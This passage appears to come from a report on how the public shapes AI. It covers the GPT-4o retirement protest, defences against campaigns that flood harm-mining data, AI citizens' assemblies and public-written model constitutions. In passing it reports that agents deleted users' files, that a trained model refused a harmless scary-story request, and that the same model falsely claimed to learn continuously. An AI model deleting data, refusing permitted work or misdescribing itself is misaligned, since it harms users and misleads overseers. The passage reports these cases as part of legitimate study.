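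The campaign was open about what it wanted, and many of the posts described a personal loss, even though the numbers alone make this look like capture. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages that used the hashtag up to March 2026, from 6,270 accounts. A language model classified the posts. Of those clear enough to classify, 11% were mainly about the campaign itself, such as those sharing petitions, and about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way GPT-4o talked, and 29% users' rights. People often organise because something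 has happened to them, so the petitions are no reason to doubt the other posts.

OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back after feedback from "a subset" of paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. When OpenAI announced the model's final retirement in January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model and OpenAI had been switching some emotional conversations to other models whatever the user selected. Even 0.1% of 100 million people would be 100,000, far more than the number of accounts using the hashtag.

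The strongest case against the campaigners is that their protest, though sincere, was a symptom of the model's harm, and that giving in to it prolonged the harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that people had criticised a version of GPT-4o for agreeing with users too readily. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

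That argument is a good reason to study the attachment, but it doesn't justify ignoring the protest. Someone can be too dependent on a chatbot and still suffer when a company removes it overnight. If every objection from an attached user counts as a further symptom, nothing that user says can count in favour of keeping the model.

The campaign left out people with the opposite interest. A user whose delusions GPT-4o had encouraged was unlikely to campaign for its removal, and may not have realised that anything was wrong. The posts were therefore good evidence that sudden withdrawal hurts some people, but poor evidence on whether the model did more good than harm. They were a much better reason to bring the model back temporarily and give longer notice than to keep it permanently.

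This would have been a clearer case of capture if the accounts had invented their losses, or if OpenAI had treated the number of posts as the number of people who wanted the model back. The posts could still distort a list of harms mined from online communities if researchers counted each of the 61,846 as a separate harm.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to limit how much each author counts. If each of the 381 accounts in Lai's data counted once, the ten busiest would fall from 28% of the total to under 3%. Researchers can still read an author's other posts, so they don't have to miss any of the harms reported by someone who has suffered several. But a limit does nothing about a campaign that uses many accounts. It would have made little difference at the FCC, where the fake comments came under millions of different names.

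Removing duplicates catches campaigns that send the same text repeatedly. It also hurts honest groups that can't afford anything better, such as charities and unions that ask members to sign a standard letter. A richer campaign can avoid the filter by paying for software that makes every letter different. A fairer method is to group near-identical posts and report both the number of groups and the number of posts. This lets readers distinguish one letter signed by 5,000 people from 5,000 independently written complaints or a single complaint.

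Proof of personhood would deal with fake accounts more directly. An organisation checks once that someone is a real and unique person, perhaps with an identity document or an iris scan, and issues them a digital credential. Websites can then confirm that each account belongs to a different person, and in well-designed systems they don't learn who that person is. But people can sell or rent out their credentials, and a lobby group can pay real people to post. Some people have no suitable documents. Others wouldn't trust the promise of anonymity, and might decide not to post about something like a mental health crisis.

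These checks suit official consultations better than forums. The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Even a confirmation email to each supposed sender could have revealed many of the false names, if the agency had the right addresses. Researchers who mine old Reddit posts can't add such a step.

Researchers can also check whether different sources report the same harm. Faking a harm in forum posts, complaints to regulators, app reviews and court records is harder than faking it in just one of them. People complained about the loss of GPT-4o on Reddit, on X and to the Federal Trade Commission, so it is very unlikely that a handful of accounts invented the complaint. But the sources aren't fully independent, because journalists write about viral posts and people on forums share the articles. Some real harms also appear in only one place. If researchers had required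 news coverage, they would have missed most of the slow, private harms that people describe on Reddit.

Researchers can also give more weight to harms that opposed groups both report, as in some experiments where the public writes a model's constitution. This works well against a single faction, but it underweights harms that only one group suffers, such as a slur that nobody else recognises or unfair pay for delivery drivers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) also warns that AI accounts could pose as members of both sides and fake the agreement. Requiring agreement is therefore a reasonable safeguard when ranking harms, but too strict when discovering them.

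Published audits would help with all of these problems, including the sponsor's own influence. A study could report how many authors contributed to each category, how old their accounts are, and how much the ranking changes without the busiest 1% of authors. Rowe and colleagues are publishing their instructions to the model and summaries of the posts, which is more than many companies would do. But the summaries lack the repeated wording that could expose a campaign. The team could compare the original posts privately, then publish a code for each group of near-identical posts and a code for each author.

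Publishing the rules can also help a campaign evade them. MLCommons keeps half of its test prompts secret for a similar reason. Researchers could publish their general method but give the exact thresholds only to independent auditors.

The most useful audit might be to attack the process deliberately. Before releasing a list, researchers could add 20,000 invented posts about a nonexistent harm to a private copy of the data and rerun the whole process. They could repeat this with the posts spread across 20 accounts and then 20,000, and with identical and varied wording. If the invented harm gets its own category and a fairly high rank, they will know which defences to fix first. The test would require little more than running the model again.

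## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

Campaigns can flood a forum because anyone can post as often as they like. Organisers of a mini-public invite people by lottery, so the most vocal people don't get extra seats. They aim for a group that resembles the population, and they give its members time to learn about a subject before asking for their views. A mini-public can be a deliberative poll, which measures how opinions change as people learn, or a citizens' assembly, in which a smaller group meets for longer and writes recommendations. Companies, governments and universities have held both kinds on the subject of AI since 2023.

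### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good chance to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample, send them a balanced briefing, and put them into small moderated groups. The groups discuss the issue and question experts who disagree with one another, and then everyone takes the survey again.

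Meta and Stanford used this method in October 2023 to ask how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who took part over a weekend. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Participants discussed the proposals by video, moderated by software that managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who hadn't volunteered to talk, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved the group through the agenda. Each group also agreed on questions for the experts.

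Another 1,108 people formed a control group, which answered both surveys but took no part in the discussions. Its answers show how much opinion would have changed without the discussions. If support for a proposal rises by 10 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, the estimated effect of deliberating is 7 points. This estimate is less reliable than one from a medical trial, because 61% of the people invited to the discussions didn't take part, while only 26% of the control group dropped out. People who will spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more willing to change their minds.

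### What Meta asked about chatbots

The table gives the percentage of participants who supported some of the proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal (shortened) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
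| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Users may interact with chatbots in any legal way, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

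In all four countries, people turned against the secret use of their conversations. They were happier for conversations to be used if users knew about it and could delete the record. This is a fairly precise answer to a product design question, and forum posts rarely provide one, because people who complain about a leak seldom say which uses of their data they would have accepted.

The last two rows show that support depends heavily on wording. After deliberating, 64% of Brazilian participants would let people use chatbots in any legal way, but only 38% would let informed users do as they like when the proposal mentioned romance. Romance with a chatbot is legal, so many people must have supported the general freedom but opposed this use of it. The phrase "within legal bounds", which appeared only in the more popular proposal, may explain part of the gap. Even so, the 26-point gap is larger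 than any change over the weekend shown in the table.

Meta and its partners put all 38 proposals to the participants. People could raise other harms in discussion, but the survey could only measure support for the listed proposals. These answered 12 questions, including whether chatbots may be offensive, read users' emotions or act as romantic partners. None of the questions asked what a company owes users when it withdraws an AI companion, so this poll could not have discovered the grief that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit.

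### From chatbots to agents

At Meta's next forum, in October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how personalised and proactive AI agents should be, according to *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Meta concluded that the public in these countries broadly supports personalised AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* puts more weight on the conditions participants set. They wanted control over their interactions, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on their own without making this clear.

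Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in November 2025 for an industry-wide forum of 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing, and to make clear that they were agents.

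Here too, the organisers chose the trade-offs. But the participants' preference for approving agents' actions is consistent with what Reddit users described a few months later, after agents had deleted their files. Based on those posts, Rowe and colleagues recommended confirmation steps. The forum is better evidence than the posts that people who have never lost a file would accept the extra step, though the posts are better evidence of what goes wrong.

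Stanford had used the same method a month earlier on proposals in Colorado's AI act. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The act covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, and the topics included work, healthcare and housing. Colorado's legislators had in effect selected the harms. The Colorado group was also so small that, even with perfect random selection, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

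### How the Belgian assembly chose its own subjects

Members of a citizens' assembly usually have more say over the agenda. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 letters to randomly selected addresses and got 1,170 positive replies. From these they drew 60 people, balancing the group by language, region, age, sex, education and several other traits.

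The group met for three weekends. On the first, members tried out 15 uses of AI, asked experts questions, and chose themes to discuss. On the second, they worked through the themes in small groups and listed what they did and didn't want from AI. On the third, experts criticised their drafts, and the members revised them and voted on each of nine messages. Nearly all the votes were close to unanimous.

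The organisers asked only broad questions about risks, opportunities and priorities, so members supplied most of the specific harms. They worried that governments would raise the retirement age because AI had made work easier, that employers would cut pay when software took over part of a job, and that social security would run short of money. They also mentioned deepfakes, the power of a few foreign companies, AI's environmental footprint, and artists who earn nothing when someone uses AI to copy their style. A broad category such as "inequality and worse jobs" in the MIT taxonomy would hide concerns as specific as the one about retirement.

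### Panels in Britain, Ireland and Switzerland

*People's Panel on AI* (Davies, 2023) describes the smallest of these exercises. The Sortition Foundation picked 12 members of the public by lot to attend the AI Fringe, a series of events around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. At the end of the week they made seven recommendations, including a global governing body, retraining funded by employers, and a "black box" recorder for AI models that would protect intellectual property but be open to the public when things went wrong.

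*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) also lists topics the panel members had wanted to hear more about, including climate, the power of technologists, the harm AI already does through social media, and practical measures against AI as a weapon of mass destruction. The last item shows that ordinary people who have had a week to think about AI also mention catastrophic harms, which hardly anyone on Reddit reports having suffered.

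In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 to discuss a narrower subject, AI in healthcare, and made 25 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The organiser, a platform for patient groups, scientists and industry, had already chosen healthcare as the setting. Jurors asked for strong regulation and wanted AI to work alongside humans.

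The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people who met for four days in November 2025 at a technical university in Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland. They began with expert talks, identified eight groups of issues, narrowed these to five, and wrote 20 proposals.

Before the assembly, a survey asked 734 residents how much six possible problems worried them. Malicious use came first (81% were very or extremely concerned), followed by deepfakes (77%), privacy (65%), AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable (63%), job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%). The assembly members, who were not limited to a fixed list, also raised dependency on AI and made it part of one of their five issues. They urged people to "keep human friends" and proposed more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together.

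### Who turns the invitation down

Organisers who select people by lot can give everyone on a list the same chance of an invitation, but they can't make people accept.

| Event | People approached | Willing to take part | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | 16,344 surveyed | 5,476 (34%) | 1,545 |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 16,200 letters | 1,170 (7%) | 60 |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 7,000 letters | 177 (2.5%) | 40 |

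Suppose half of a population distrusts AI, and 2% of those people accept an invitation to join an assembly, compared with 4% of everyone else. Only a third of the volunteers will distrust AI, and if the organisers choose members from the volunteers by lot, about a third of the assembly will distrust it too. Balancing the assembly by age, sex and education won't fix this if the people who refuse are similar to those who accept in all three respects.

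Of the 734 people who answered the Swiss organisers' survey, 44% had been to university and 11% placed themselves clearly on the political right. Among the 177 who volunteered for four days of meetings, the figures were 49% and 7%. Weighted selection brought the share of graduates down to 37.5% and the share on the right up to 8%. But nobody knows the views of the more than 6,000 people who didn't answer the letter. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some people who didn't feel familiar with AI.

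The Belgian team worked harder than most to get reluctant people to come. They sent half their letters to people in poorer circumstances, paid each member €320, and provided childcare. All 60 members turned up on the first day, and only three left early. But people with no more than primary schooling made up 3% of the group, against a target of 7%.

Meta's participants were less random than the term "deliberative poll" suggests, because the polling firm YouGov recruited them from its online panels, which people choose to join. About 60% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, which seems high for the general public less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and describe them as generalisable to each country's population. That claim is too strong, because weighting can't recover the views of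 people who never join a panel, just as it can't recover the views of people who never post on a forum. The samples probably still represent the public much better than Reddit users do.

### What a campaign could do to a lottery

In California, a campaign sent an air-quality agency about 20,000 emails. If the campaign had had 20,000 supporters among the three million addresses that the Belgian organisers drew from, about 108 of them would have received a letter. If they had accepted as often as everyone else, eight would have volunteered, and they would have filled 0.4 of the 60 seats on average. Sending more emails wouldn't have changed that, and neither would inventing supporters, because invented people have no address.

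However, a campaign can still gain extra seats if many other invitees refuse. If the campaign had persuaded all 108 to accept, they would have made up 8.5% of the volunteers and filled about five seats, nearly 13 times their share of the addresses. (This ignores the balancing by age, region and other traits.) Five committed people can affect a discussion among 60, though they would still have to convince the others. A high acceptance rate therefore makes a lottery harder to capture as well as more representative.

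A company or lobby group would do better to influence what all 60 people hear. It could help write the question or the briefing, supply the experts, or pay for the event. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* examines this kind of influence in detail. Petit and Oleart (2026) attended the Belgian panel and an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds, and argue that both panels built support for policies that suited big technology companies.

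The Commission's panel considered how to develop "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left little room to ask whether anyone should develop them. One expert came from the carmaker Renault, and the organisers showed the company's promotional video on its industrial metaverse without presenting a critical view alongside it. The consultancy that ran both panels had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology, and had an interest in it taking place whatever the consultancy's position on virtual worlds.

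In Belgium, most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart found no critical experts from trade unions or digital rights groups. They also report that the organisers changed the experts for the last weekend because members had been very critical of AI early on. When one member pointed out that talks on AI in defence mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else.

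These are serious failings, and the change of experts is the most worrying because it suggests that the organisers had an idea of what a balanced conclusion would look like. But Petit and Oleart exaggerate when they describe the economic proposals as mostly about private investment and low taxes. In their text, the members suggest a tax on robots to pay for retraining, call for re-examining the economic system, and warn that a few companies' monopolies could endanger democracy. Petit and Oleart could also follow only the French-speaking small groups, although they heard the Dutch speakers in the full sessions.

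The AI Center at EPFL, the university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly, and one of the centre's professors gave the introductory talk on AI. The members then asked the government for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. The organiser may have influenced them, or they may simply have agreed with the wider public, since 57% of people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Still, an organiser that might benefit from a recommendation would do well to let someone else give the opening talk.

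### Confident speakers and changing minds

In small groups, a few confident people can do most of the talking and pull everyone else towards their views. Stanford's software is meant to prevent this by controlling the speaking queue and prompting quiet members. Participants in the 2023 forum rated the small groups above 8 out of 10 on average, but people can rate a discussion highly even when someone else dominated it.

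A better test is who moved towards whom. If men dominated, women would usually end up closer to men's original views. In Spain, women did move towards men on whether informed users should be free to have romances with chatbots, which narrowed the gap from 19 points to 12. But in Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 points to 14. These mixed results are evidence against a general pull towards men's opinions. They don't show that everyone got an equal hearing, since people can be talked over without changing their minds. One Belgian member abstained from a vote because he felt he had had very little chance to join the debate.

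Views of AI also became more favourable at every event that published a comparison. In the 2023 forum, the share of Spaniards who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75%, and the share of Americans from 50% to 54%. Belgian members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while their belief that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Swiss members reported a more positive view.

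One explanation is that people fear AI less once they understand it. Another is that the organisers, who included a company that makes chatbots, an AI research centre and a government that wanted investment, presented AI in a flattering way. The 2023 results partly support the first explanation, because people also became more alert to certain problems. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%, and the share of Germans who saw a privacy concern rose from 59% to 69%. The Belgian results are harder to defend, because the experts changed and the published comparison had no control group.

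Organisers could test this by giving half of the groups a briefing from the company's advisers and the other half a briefing from its critics. If both halves reached similar conclusions, it would be much harder to argue that the briefings had produced them.

### What the sponsors did with the results

Meta published the results of its forums so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them, according to Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Meta also promises to report periodically on how each forum affects its decisions. Yet its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, describes what participants wanted but names no product that changed as a result. Cohere's head of AI said that the findings underscored the company's existing priorities. That may well be true, but welcoming results a company already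 agreed with is little evidence that it is willing to listen.

The 2023 forum produced a clearer test. At least 73% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. Anyone can check whether Meta's chatbots will play a romantic partner, and if they do, Meta should have to explain why. There may be good reasons to overrule the majority, such as an adult's right to run their own private life.

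The Belgian panel came too late to influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on the law in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The organisers asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations because, they argued, technical advice would soon be out of date, but this also made the result easy to ignore. When the panel presented its report to policymakers and companies, the Belgian presidency acknowledged in *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the Act.

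The British panel had no authority over the summit it was watching. Technology executives praised the panel at the closing event, and Davies asked the audience to commit to championing its recommendations. The organisers call the Swiss proposals a "working basis" for further reflection.

An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Irish assemblies have been influential before. The one on abortion, for example, was followed by a referendum. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly, which could revisit subjects as the technology changes and ask ministers what happened to its earlier advice.

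### Compared with mining

| | Mining Reddit (Rowe and colleagues) | Deliberative poll (Meta, 2023) | Citizens' assembly (Belgium, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3,515 to run the model, without salaries | Recruitment, briefing and staff for four countries | Up to €19,200 in members' fees alone |
| Speed | Can pick up a product change within days | One weekend, then about five months to publication | Four and a half months from letters to presentation |
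| Breadth | 47 narrower harm categories | 38 prepared proposals | Nine messages on themes the members chose |
| Authority | None | Advice to a company | Advice to governments and companies |

Small groups often miss rare harms. If a harm affects 1% of people, the chance that a random group of n people includes nobody who has suffered it is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 67% for a group of 40 and 55% for a group of 60. For a group of 393, the number of Americans in Meta's forum, the chance is about 2%, but a member who has suffered the harm may not mention it to strangers on a video call, particularly if it involves a chatbot they loved. On Reddit, by contrast, thousands of posts described losing one.

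Mini-publics do better on questions that forum posts cannot answer, however many are collected, such as how much notice a company should give before it retires an AI companion, or whether it should discourage users from becoming attached to one. The members have to listen to people who disagree, weigh the drawbacks, and say what they would accept. They are also more likely than forum users to include people who have never had the problem but would face higher prices or extra warnings if it were addressed.

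Assembly members may not have the right to decide for everyone else. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." People outside the assembly have not heard the arguments and did not elect the members. Fishkin's approach partly answers this by treating the result as what the wider public would think under good conditions, but that depends on a fair briefing and on enough people accepting the invitation. This is a good reason for a company or government to take the advice seriously and reply to it in public, but a weaker reason to make the advice binding, unless voters or their representatives have agreed to that beforehand.

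## Experiments in which the public writes a model's constitution

The people at Meta's forum could say how they wanted chatbots to behave, but Meta then had to decide how to respond. The public can influence a model more directly by writing its constitution, the written set of principles that developers use to train it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers documented every step from the first vote to the finished model.

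### From 1,002 people to 75 principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this requirement had attracted spam. The requirement probably excluded most people with little interest in AI. The researchers doubted that it would bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having both read about AI and talked about it.

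Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out the method behind it. The researchers began with 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", because people in the pilots were often confused without examples. They based seven seeds on Anthropic's existing constitution and wrote the others to cover a range of views. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper says 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

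The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements, leaving 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", since the model had no way to report anything. According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, moderators also removed statements about the product's capabilities. These rules make sense for training but make harms harder to discover. For example, moderators would probably have removed a statement that the company should warn users before retiring a model.

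Next, the researchers ranked the statements by consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They matched that number because they worried that training might fail if the two documents differed too much. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the length of the company's document determined how much public agreement a statement needed to be included. Finally, they merged similar statements by hand and turned each into an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

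### How Polis scores a statement

Polis stores votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. People vote on only some of the statements, so most of the grid is empty and the software estimates the missing votes. It then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most, plots each person as a point on a two-dimensional map, and groups nearby points together. The software has no data on people's age, sex or politics, so the groups depend only on how people vote. In Anthropic's experiment it found two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants.

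To score a statement, Polis multiplies its rate of agreement in each group:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₁ is the share of the first group's votes that were "agree", and k is the number of groups. Suppose one group has 80% of the voters and another has 20%.

| Statement | Support in large group | Support in small group | Average support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
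| B | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |
| C | 30% | 90% | 42% | 0.27 |

An ordinary vote would rank A first, but Polis ranks B first because both groups mostly accept it. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says the formula is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". With this formula, even one small group can block a statement that everyone else supports.

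The formula also offers some protection against campaigns. If a faction brought in a thousand extra supporters of A and they all joined the large group, support there might rise to almost 100%, but A's score would only go from 0.18 to about 0.20, because most of the small group would still not support it. However, if the newcomers voted as a bloc and formed their own group, they could block whatever they disliked.

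However, the formula can screen out statements about harms that only a minority suffers. Suppose statement C is that the AI should never use a slur that only the small group recognises. Many people in the large group might pass because they don't know the word, and a pass lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does. A minority of 20 people out of 1,000 would be even worse off, because they are unlikely to form their own group and so couldn't block anything.

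Anthropic's cutoff worked out at a score of 0.723, which with two groups means about 85% support in each, so B would have failed along with A and C. A minority's concern could still pass if most other people sympathised, as happened with a principle about making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The concerns most likely to be excluded are those that other people have never heard of or don't believe.

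Scores also depend on details that participants never see. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if the software finds two groups but only 0.44 if it finds five. The Computational Democracy Project suggests adding one to the number of "agree" votes and two to the total, so that a few early votes don't count for too much. With this adjustment, a statement that only four people in each of two groups had seen, and all had supported, would score (5/6)², or 0.69, just missing Anthropic's cutoff. A good idea added late could therefore be excluded because few people saw it.

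### What the public wanted that Anthropic hadn't written

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it mostly described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid. Only Anthropic's included instructions to avoid giving the impression of medical expertise and to prefer answers suitable for children.

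Huang and colleagues think the seed statements made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the public constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution. This explains only a small part of the overlap, but it means the public's list was not entirely independent of the company's.

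None of the seven more divisive seed statements, on subjects such as marginalised communities, historical injustice, free speech and non-Western perspectives, made it into the final list. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, while the public's has none. The American participants may have rejected the idea or not cared about it, but most of the people it would have protected live outside the United States and could not vote.

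Anthropic's constitution also had a rule, absent from the public's, to choose the answer "least intended to build a relationship with the user". The public's rules favour answers that are friendly, promote good mental health and don't lead a person on, which is arguably closer to what users later valued in GPT-4o.

### What the principles changed

Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution, using the same data and settings for both. In Constitutional AI, the company's training method, a model first revises its own answers to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. Then it produces pairs of answers, and a second model judges which one better follows a given principle. Those judgements become the reward signal for further training.

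| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points, borrowed from chess, measure how often raters preferred one model to another. The largest difference in the table is 22 points, which is small because a model with that lead wins only about 53% of comparisons. It is also unclear which model did better, because the paper's text calls the measure harmlessness but its table labels it "harmfulness".

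The clearest improvement was on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine areas tested, especially disability, which fits the new principle on accessibility. But Anthropic describes the overall difference as small, and it trained only one final model on each constitution, so the experiment doesn't show how much two models with the same principles would differ by chance.

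Individual answers differed more noticeably. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model declined to give a view. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers don't show how often ordinary users would notice any.

Some of the changes were probably not what voters had in mind. One public principle was "Choose the response that is least scary", and the resulting model refused a user's request for a scary story. Many people who voted for that principle were presumably thinking of threatening machines. Another principle favoured answers that show learning and improvement. The model trained on it misleadingly claimed to be learning continuously, even though several other principles required honesty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

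The principles may have had so little effect overall for several reasons. Some principles, such as choosing the "most worthwhile" response, are too vague to change much. Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of user requests, which it says was "likely a mistake" because some public principles were irrelevant to those requests. For example, a principle on accessibility can do little if hardly any of the requests involve disability. The team also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any specific principle.

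In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment. But in January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution for Claude, which its own staff had mostly written.

### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI avoided some of the problems with abstract principles by asking people to judge specific answers. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria.

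The company then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

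The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why the model agreed with participants. The Spec is also vague enough that another model might have interpreted it differently.

OpenAI tried using both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, but the automated system missed this preference. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally but didn't ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

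One adopted change clarified a rule on political persuasion. In the wording reproduced by OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general" persuasive content, while the new text allows content written for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid manipulating particular people or groups by exploiting their characteristics.

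Many participants also wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the first request because of the risk of mass political targeting and postponed the second until it had done more research and product work.

The refusal on political content is defensible, because someone who ranks four versions of a single campaign message has no reason to think about a million different messages, each aimed at one voter's fears. OpenAI has since kept the same position, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualised campaign messages for distribution even if a person reviews them first. Still, the public's influence was limited. The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while OpenAI turned down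 or postponed requests that would have changed what its models do.

### Interviews and focus groups

Votes and rankings show what people prefer but often not why. In *What are human values*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) had a language model interview 500 Americans about the values they would want a chatbot to apply to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network whose links point from one value to another that people consider wiser.

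This method can give a minority more influence than Polis does. Values from women who had sought advice about an abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. The method relies on other participants recognising good judgement, so a majority that distrusted the women could still have voted their values down. In the trial, 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it measures how people felt about the process, not how a model would behave. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the project's first report, Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*.

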